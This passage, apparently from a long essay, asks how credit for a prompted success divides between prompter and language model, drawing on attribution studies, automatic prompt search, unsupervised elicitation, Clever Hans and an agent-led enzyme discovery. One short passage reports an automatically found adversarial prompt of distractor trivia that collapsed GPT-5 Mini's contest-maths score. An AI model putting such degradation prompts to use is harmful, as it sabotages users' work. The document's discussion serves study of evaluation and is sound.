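The teacher gets 53 points for typing the same two tokens that get someone else 18. Most of those 53 points are for solutions the teacher could have written but didn't. This scoring makes sense for a school deciding whether to pay for the model, since the model would add little to what the teacher can already do, but it is a poor measure of who solved the problems in this test.

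The third row of the table shows that the meaning of "model alone" matters just as much. Olmo scored 42% with a prompt that stated the problem, asked for a step-by-step solution and specified the form of the answer, and someone had to write that prompt. If "alone" means without any prompt, Olmo scores zero, because it has no problem to solve. The prompter and the model then get equal credit, as two contributors always do when both are indispensable. By the same rule, a surgeon and the porter who unlocks the operating theatre would get equal credit for a successful operation.

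The result can also change with the number of contributors we count. Suppose we treat the standard prompt and the cue as separate contributions. The model and the standard prompt score 42 together, adding the cue brings the score to 78, and every other combination scores zero. Averaging over the six possible orders gives the model 33 points, the standard prompt 33 and the cue 12. A person who supplied both the prompt and the cue gets 45 points, compared with 39 for the same work when the two count as one contribution.

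We can use Olmo's two scores to credit a person who knows no mathematics with 18, 39 or 45 points out of 78, depending on what we compare the result with. The arithmetic is correct each time, but the scores don't determine which comparison to use.

### The same prompts on two models

Experiments can at least make the comparison explicit. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when people get a better model. It used OpenAI's image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 instead of language models, but the design would work for either. The 1,893 people in the final sample each had at least ten attempts to recreate a target picture by writing prompts. The researchers assigned the models at random without telling people which one they had. They scored each prompt by how closely its images resembled the target,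 using a neural network that represents images as lists of numbers.

People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer and were more likely to refine an earlier prompt than to start again. Jahani and colleagues later ran both groups' prompts on both models to separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts. The table shows the gain in similarity to the target over DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

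| Prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Written for DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues attribute 51% of the total gain to the better model and almost all the rest to people adapting their prompts. This split depends on upgrading the model first and then the prompts. In the opposite order, using the new prompts on the old model adds only 0.0020, which is 12% of the total gain and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the better model accounts for the other 88%. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, attributes about 70% of the gain to the model and 30% to the prompts.

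Either order is valid, because the new prompts mostly help when used with the new model. Jahani and colleagues chose the order in which companies usually upgrade, which suits their question about what a company loses if its staff keep writing prompts the old way. Both groups wrote prompts, so the 48% is a share of the improvement between models and doesn't show that people are responsible for half of a good picture. The improvement was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

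A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 silently rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or changed the prompt's meaning. It had the person's words but not the target picture, so it could not identify which details were missing. The same rewriting might have helped on a task with no fixed target, such as making an attractive poster.

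### Skill at working with AI

If the prompter's contribution matters, some people should be consistently better at prompting than others. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) tested this with 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI assistant. The study used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability at the same time. A person who answers hard questions correctly gets a higher ability estimate than one who answers the same number of easy ones. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI.

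A statistical model that treated working alone and working with AI as two abilities fitted the data better than a model with one. People who were good at inferring what others know and think, a skill called theory of mind, did better than others when working with AI, but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that such people are better at judging what information the assistant has and lacks, and explain themselves accordingly. This is a correlation, so some related trait could be responsible.

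Both assistants were post-trained. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, raised it by 23. People therefore lost far more by having no assistant than by having the weaker one. GPT-4o's contribution is 29 points if people would otherwise have worked without an assistant, but 6 if they would have used Llama. The value of a prompter likewise depends on who else could have written the prompt.

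*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) criticises studies that only compare people alone with people who have AI. This comparison doesn't distinguish an assistant that does the person's work from one that adds something the person lacks. It also leaves out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could attempt alone, where collaboration may matter most.

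### Prompts that models write

A stricter test of the prompter's share is to have a program write the prompt instead of a person. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues did this in 2022, in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. They gave a language model examples of a task and had it propose instructions, and a program kept the instructions that scored best.

A more recent example is *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the program that failed to beat a two-token cue on Olmo. It starts with a short prompt and runs it on a few training problems. A language model then receives the prompt, the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler error, and proposes a revision. If the revision scores higher on the same problems, it joins a pool of candidates. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one problem, so it doesn't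 discard a prompt that is poor overall but handles an unusual case well.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this on six tasks, including contest mathematics and questions that require searching several documents. GEPA raised the average score of the post-trained Qwen3 8B from 45.2% to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning reached 48.9% with 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 7,000 at most. Reinforcement learning still did better on AIME 2025, scoring 38.0% against GEPA's 32.0%. A variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts lowered Qwen's score on an instruction-following test from 36.9% to 28.2%.

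The resulting prompts contain detailed instructions for doing the task. In one task, the model has to write a second search query after reading a summary of what the first one found. The starting prompt contains only a request for the query. GEPA's version runs to about a page and includes advice to look for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the summary covers a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. Advice like this can also help other models. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0% to 62.0%, while prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini raised it to 65.2%.

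These gains were measured against very basic starting prompts, so they don't show that GEPA can replace a skilled prompter. GEPA took over the wording and much of the method, but people still supplied the training problems, correct answers and scoring rules that defined success.

When Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that lower a model's score, it found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The prompt still asked for an answer in the correct format, but it also mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. The model usually ended its response by copying the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. A prompter's contribution can therefore be negative, which an information share would not show.

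### Labels without a person

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the 2025 paper that compared random labelling errors with a model's own, tried to do without the correct answers as well. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, has a base model label a set of examples and then uses those labels to prompt or fine-tune the same model. The examples might be solutions to mathematics problems, each of which needs the label "true" or "false". The method searches for labels that give a high value of

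$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions}$$

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. The second term rules out trivial solutions such as labelling everything "true", because two different answers to the same problem can't both be right.

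The search works as follows:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, has the model label it in light of the existing labels, and fixes any contradictions.
3. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

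*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports the following accuracies for Llama 3.1 base models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. The labels in the second column are correct answers, except in the third task, where they are the judgments of individual human annotators.

| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution right? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
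| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The blog task is the clearest case of a model outperforming its prompters. The model guessed the author's gender correctly 80% of the time. Human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so they could not have taught the model to reach that accuracy.

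The researchers also used the method to train an assistant from the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet. During reinforcement learning, a model trained on the method's labels scored the assistant's outputs. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained the same way on Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

Follow-up work makes the method look less special, though it supports the idea that the base models already had most of these skills. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that prompts with randomly labelled examples achieved 53 to 93% of the gain from correctly labelled ones. They achieved 83 to 100% of it with a simple procedure that fed the model's predictions back as examples and removed contradictions between them.

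Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original results. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions used the answer key, because it required all answers with the same correct label to receive the same label. Labeling one obvious falsehood could therefore determine the labels of several harder ones. When they ran the published code on the task of comparing replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. The original prompts also ended with a stray space. After "The capital of France is" and a space, Llama tends to continue with a number, because its tokens for words normally include the space before them. Removing the space improved the scores without labels slightly and the scores with random labels more, so some of the method's apparent benefit came from compensating for this error.

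Correct labels added another 10 points or so when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. The unsupervised methods they tested gained less, and in most cases nothing. The researchers suggest that the larger training runs taught the models something new, which a model's own labels can't do.

A model's labels can also be consistent but follow the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama base models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, with a note that a character agreed with one of them. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points, even though the character was right only half the time. When the prompt asked whether political statements were true, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning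 instead. The methods were about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about arithmetic. The researchers did not test internal coherence maximisation, but they did test the less computationally demanding procedure that feeds predictions back as examples.

Failures like these are hard to notice without some correct answers to check against, and unsupervised methods are meant to work without such answers. A person who checked just fifty labels could discover that a model had sorted statements by party, though the check would supply only a tiny share of the information.

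Opinions raise a further difficulty, because the correct label depends on whose opinion it is. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used internal coherence maximisation to predict how people in different countries would answer survey questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, the model's own labels gave 71.7% accuracy on a set of global surveys, compared with 71.2% for real survey answers. The method helped substantially for Turkey and Jordan, but it gave no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made predictions worse for Brazil.

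*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that when no one supplies labels, the information they would have provided comes from pretraining. Labels with high joint probability under the pretrained model have short descriptions under that model, so searching for coherent labels means searching for a rule that is simple by the model's standard. On this account the process as a whole is only partly unsupervised, because people supplied much of the information when they wrote the training text.

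The training text can't supply a preference that belongs to one person. "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models", the paper that introduced internal coherence maximisation, demonstrates this with an invented person who likes poems about the sun. In each pair of poems, only one contained the word "sun", and that one counted as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. No amount of searching for coherent labels would have revealed this person's preference, but a prompter could have stated it in one short sentence.

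## Who deserves the credit for a prompted success

Credit is easy to assign when a response reflects the prompter's taste for poems about the sun, because only the prompter can tell the model about that taste. The quality of a proof or a shrewd reply could come from either the prompter or the model, and observers of similar conversations have reached opposite conclusions about which.

### The interviewer in the mirror

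The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski compared three published interviews with language models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, described a scene between children to LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, and was impressed by how well it followed what each child was thinking. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, interviewed LaMDA and decided that it was sentient. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and David Bender asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel. GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes, and Hofstadter concluded that it was clueless.

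Sejnowski suggests that each interviewer saw a reflection of themselves. The Salk Institute (2023) quotes him saying that when he talks to ChatGPT, another neuroscientist seems to be talking back. He calls this a reverse Turing test because the conversation reveals the person's intelligence and beliefs, whereas in Turing's original test a person judges a machine by its conversation. He also compares chatbots to a mirror in the Harry Potter books that shows people what they most want to see.

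Language models can easily reflect a prompter's assumptions, because they continue the kind of document that the prompt implies. Lemoine asked LaMDA whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and a transcript containing that question most naturally continues with a yes. Similarly, text that asks for a world record usually goes on to give one. When a prompt told GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real", it caught many of them, so the nonsense answers Hofstadter got depended partly on how he asked.

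But reflection explains a model's tone and opinions much better than its correct answers. The people who prompted Llama 2 with names and birth years could get 1939 for Peter Grünberg without knowing when he was born. A defender of Sejnowski could reply that few answers in the three interviews could be checked, and that people often form their views of a model's intelligence in conversations like these. That is a good reason to distrust such impressions, but it doesn't show that the model's abilities come from the prompter.

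The person questioning a model may not be the one who shapes its behavior. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), interrogators talked to a human and a machine at the same time and decided which was which. With suitable prompts, three AI systems passed as the human at least half the time. The researchers supplied those prompts, so they deserve some of the credit for the convincing performances, while the interrogators deserve little.

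### A horse and a typing hand

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed Hans could do arithmetic, and a commission of experts found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found by experiment that Hans did well only when the questioner knew the answer and Hans could see the questioner. Questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads at the right tap.

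A number from 1 to 16 carries 4 bits, and the timing of the questioner's head movement supplied all four. Hans contributed the tapping and his skill at reading people. Similarly, if a base model lists one candidate answer after another and a person stops it at the right one, the person has chosen the answer.

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who cannot speak, often someone with autism, while that person types. Many families believed the method had revealed hidden intelligence. In 1993, researchers in New York state showed pictures to 12 such people and their helpers, sometimes giving the two different pictures without telling them. When the pictures differed, the pairs typed correct names only for the pictures the helpers had seen. The helpers had unknowingly written the messages themselves.

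The matching test for a language model is to hide the answer from everyone who can influence the output. The prompter must choose the wording before seeing the question, and whoever stops, repeats or selects the outputs must not know the answer either. The "Okay" cue passes this test because the same two tokens were used for 500 problems and were found without an answer key, but pass@256 fails because it relies on one.

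Long conversations need a stricter check, because a person can steer a model with small expressions of doubt or approval. As with the pictures, a tester could give the prompter and the model different versions of a problem. Suppose 834 music students make up two-thirds of a school in the prompter's version and three-quarters in the model's. The correct answers are 1,251 and 1,112, respectively. If the model's final answer is 1,251, it probably came from the prompter.

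A prompter who doesn't know the answer may prompt less well, so a blind test could miss real ability. Supporters of facilitated communication similarly argued that testing made people anxious and broke their trust in the helper. This is a reasonable worry about people, though the 1993 tests kept the physical support and withheld only what the picture was from the helper. It matters less for a language model, because a tester can restart it from the same state as often as necessary. Failure under blind prompting doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill, but it means that successes with a knowing prompter are no longer evidence for the skill.

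### Socrates and the square

A more generous view of the questioner is that good questions bring out what is already there. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy with no training in geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy doubles the sides, which gives 16 square feet instead of 8. He then tries sides of three feet, which gives 9, and admits he doesn't know. Socrates draws diagonals, and after a few more questions the boy agrees that a square built on the diagonal has an area of 8. Socrates says he taught the boy nothing, and that the boy recollected what his soul had learned before birth.

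Readers have long objected that Socrates' questions are leading. He introduces the diagonal himself, and the boy mostly just agrees or counts, so a boy who said yes to everything would have done nearly as well. The scholar Gregory Vlastos defended Socrates by pointing out that earlier questions had drawn the boy into wrong answers, so he couldn't succeed just by following hints and had to judge each step for himself.

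The dialogue can't settle who deserves the credit, because Socrates never tries to lead the boy to a false conclusion after drawing the diagonals. Researchers have run that experiment on language models. Codex followed faulty addition steps to wrong answers, as a boy who agreed with everything would. GPT-4 Turbo solved nearly all the coin-flip problems even though the examples in its prompt contained faulty reasoning, which is better evidence that the prompt only drew out a skill the model already had.

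Socrates proposes his own check, which is to ask the boy the same things many times and in different ways. He says this will turn the boy's new opinions, which are like a dream, into knowledge. For instance, a boy who had understood the diagram might work out how to halve the square's area by joining the midpoints of its sides, while one who had merely agreed would have no basis for an answer. Testing a prompt on problems its author never considered serves the same purpose.

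For a base model, the "earlier life" is the training data, which researchers can edit, as Wang and colleagues did to make "chicken" a reasoning cue. A prompt therefore often does draw out what is already there, but much of the credit then goes to the people who wrote and chose the training text.

The questioner may still deserve a lot of credit. In the *Theaetetus*, another of Plato's dialogues, Socrates compares himself to a midwife because he produces no ideas of his own but can tell whether other people's are sound. A prompter who recognises the one correct proof in a thousand outputs has that skill, though someone who types "Okay" doesn't need it.

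### An ability of the pair

The argument so far assumes that an ability belongs to either the model or the prompter. But Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis covers only what a model can do, and they leave what a user can do with the model to another paper.

The results a person gets with a model can be a poor measure of either one's ability. In 2016, a DeepMind employee sat opposite the Go champion Lee Sedol and placed stones where the program AlphaGo recommended. They won four games out of five, but the wins aren't evidence of the employee's own skill at Go. A model might also write good proofs for a user who can't tell them from bad ones, and so can't exploit the model's ability.

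Some philosophers go further and treat the person and the tool as one thinking system. In a 1998 thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook can be part of Otto's memory because it does for him what memory does for Inga.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked in *ChatGPT, extended* whether a language model's abilities can extend beyond its weights in this way. They built a system called Digital Andy around a post-trained GPT-3.5 model. When a user asks a question, a program searches 58 of Clark's publications, puts the most relevant passages into the prompt and sends it to the model.

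Part of their test turned up a latent capability. Without the passages, the model didn't recognise "wideware", a term that Clark uses, when given the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, but it explained the term correctly when told to impersonate Clark. No instruction helped with a question about Lolo, Clark's cat. The model could answer only when the program retrieved a paragraph that mentioned the cat by name. So the knowledge of wideware was already in the weights, while the information about Lolo had to come from the prompt. The evidence is informal, since there were only 20 main test questions and the researchers judged the answers themselves.

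Smart and colleagues argue that people can use an outside source for something they already know. If Inga chooses to look up an address in her notebook, the notebook guides her that time, even though she could have remembered the address. This suggests that credit for an answer should depend on how someone actually produced it, regardless of what they could have done alone.

Smart and colleagues found a more serious problem with who starts the process. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas Digital Andy's model runs only when a program sends it a prompt. One could just as well call the model part of the program's extended system as call the program part of the model's. The lead author therefore doubts that Digital Andy is an extended AI system, though the three disagree about how much the problem matters. Newer models that decide when to search avoid this problem.

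By the same reasoning, a base model doesn't extend itself through its prompter, because it never uses one. If anyone's mind is extended, it is the prompter's. However, Clark and Chalmers also required that Otto trust his notebook almost automatically, and a person who reads 100 outputs and rejects 99 hardly trusts the model that way. Defenders of the extended mind can point to long multiplication on paper, which many of them count as extended thinking even though people check their work.

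Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a category between a person's own intended creation and an extended mind. In their view, generated text can become part of a person's creative intentions, which makes using a model somewhat more like working with another person than like reading a notebook. This seems right for a writer who changes a story after seeing an unexpected continuation, but it fits poorly with a program that puts the same cue before each of 500 problems.

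Crediting the prompter and the model as a pair avoids an artificial division, but it can hide whether the ability will remain when the prompter leaves, which a user needs to know. With the colon prompt, anyone can take over. With a page of expert guidance, the ability remains as long as someone keeps the page. If the prompter was correcting mistakes throughout the conversation, the ability probably won't remain.

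### Credit that nobody has to divide

Philosophers have a similar dispute about testimony, meaning what people learn from one another. John Greco holds that people know something when their own intellectual ability leads them to believe the truth, and that they deserve credit for this. Jennifer Lackey replies with the case of Morris, who arrives at a Chicago station and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The stranger knows the city and gives perfect directions. Morris now knows the way, but the credit seems to belong to the stranger.

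Greco answers that credit can be shared. If a footballer taps a brilliant pass into an open goal, the passer deserves more credit, but the scorer still deserves some. But a player who isn't paying attention when the ball bounces in off his head deserves none. Morris is like the scorer because he used his own judgment to choose a plausible person to ask and to understand the answer.

This is a helpful way to think about prompting because credit of this kind has no fixed total. If a base model writes a correct proof and a person picks it out of a thousand outputs, we can praise the person's judgment without giving the model less credit for the proof. The numerical shares in the previous section have a fixed total, so raising one contributor's share means lowering another's.

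Lackey objects that the standard is now too easy to meet. If asking a stranger is enough to earn Morris credit for his knowledge, a similar contribution might earn someone credit for a belief that is true only by luck. With language models, a loose standard would credit everyone from the typist to the people who wrote the training text.

One possible fix is to give credit only for contributions that came from a skill that would also work in similar cases. A lucky typo fails this test. Wang and colleagues' search passes because it found useful openings for both Olmo and Qwen, so they deserve credit for the cue. Someone who copies "Okay" from their paper deserves about as much credit as someone who looks up a phone number. Olmo's algebra also passes, because it works on many problems. Crediting Olmo in this sense means only that an ability of the model explains the success, not that Olmo deserves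 gratitude.

Legal authorship is a separate question from credit. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) states that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, which can include arranging the material creatively. The office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) quotes the office's reasoning that prompts convey ideas, which copyright does not protect, and that users don't control how the system processes them. According to Complete Music Update (2025), commenters disagreed about detailed, repeatedly revised prompts. Universal Music compared a prompter to someone who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then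 claims co-ownership. Copyright doesn't depend on skill or quality, so a person could find the one phrase that gets a model to prove a theorem and still own no copyright in the proof.

### How far people guided an enzyme search

Post-trained agents can now work for many hours on a single request, which leaves the prompter less to do but makes the remaining contribution harder to see. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports a finding that Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, combines a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) with a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA. Similar repeats led scientists to CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method.

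张 (2026) reported in *人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that the search started from one prompt asking for noteworthy new reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, narrowing nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. One agent noticed the repeats while looking at the raw sequence beside an unusual enzyme. It compared the enzyme with known families, searched the literature and submitted the case for human review.

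The agents narrowed 200,000 candidates to 20, which takes about 13 bits of selection. If the reviewers then chose this system from the 20, they added at most 4.3 bits. But people had also made choices before the search began. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they picked this family of enzymes as their test case. The family had already yielded biotechnology tools, so it was a promising place to look.

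Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the company's accounts of the human role. The announcement limited that role to the initial prompt and the lab work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report describes a search without human intervention, then a phase in which its authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. These accounts are compatible if "finding" means noticing the repeats, but the announcement leaves out that people directed the analysis of what the agents had found.

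Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published the finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search.

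This is the Clever Hans problem on a larger scale, since a hint could have reached the agents through the prompt or through training. Yoon and colleagues report that the session records show Claude spotting the repeats in the DNA itself, and that signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the model noticed the repeats, but it can't show why the agents were searching in a fruitful place. Running the same kind of prompt on enzyme families that nobody involved had studied would be a better test.

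Other biologists questioned whether noticing a pattern is a discovery. In an *MIT Technology Review* article summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), one biologist says that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic did not yet know what this system does. On the published evidence, Claude deserves most of the credit for spotting the repeats in this search, though the Copenhagen team may well have seen them first. The credit for explaining their function is still open.

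### Generality and independence

The people who build a system can also supply its apparent intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet warns against confusing the two. A chess program may play superbly because its engineers understood chess and wrote that understanding into it. Chollet therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and averages, his formula has the form

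$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

The numerator is higher when the test problems differ more from what the system has encountered. The denominator counts what the developers built in and what the system learned from data, to the extent that these are relevant to the task. Chollet also wants tests to use problems the developers did not anticipate, because otherwise they could have prepared the answers.

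A prompt also belongs in the denominator of Chollet's measure. The "Okay" cue adds almost nothing to it, while a full procedure for column addition adds a lot. But Olmo's denominator already includes an enormous amount of training text, some of which its developers chose to teach reasoning. The training text therefore counts against a base model's intelligence far more than a short prompt does. Someone who only wants a problem solved may not care how efficiently the model acquired the skill.

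Needing someone to set its tasks may make a base model less independent without making it less general. A scholar who could answer questions in every field but never chose a topic, for example, would have very general knowledge and little initiative. But needing different expert help for each kind of task would count against the model's generality.

The evidence for base models is mixed. One cue worked for Olmo in both mathematics and programming, but Qwen's cue made it worse at programming, and a Llama model didn't respond to any cue. Solved examples have to change with the task, though a program can often get a model to label its own examples. A model that needs help is still nearly as general if a program can supply that help without knowing the answers.

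However, some skills require independence. Someone running an experiment has to notice when a result looks wrong and decide what to do next. A base model that continues from a mistaken step is worse at that task, even if its individual calculations are good, and so its range is narrower. A standing instruction to check each step might fix this while leaving every judgment to the model. The enzyme search suggests that agents can keep such work going for 21 hours, but those agents had post-training, which a base model lacks.
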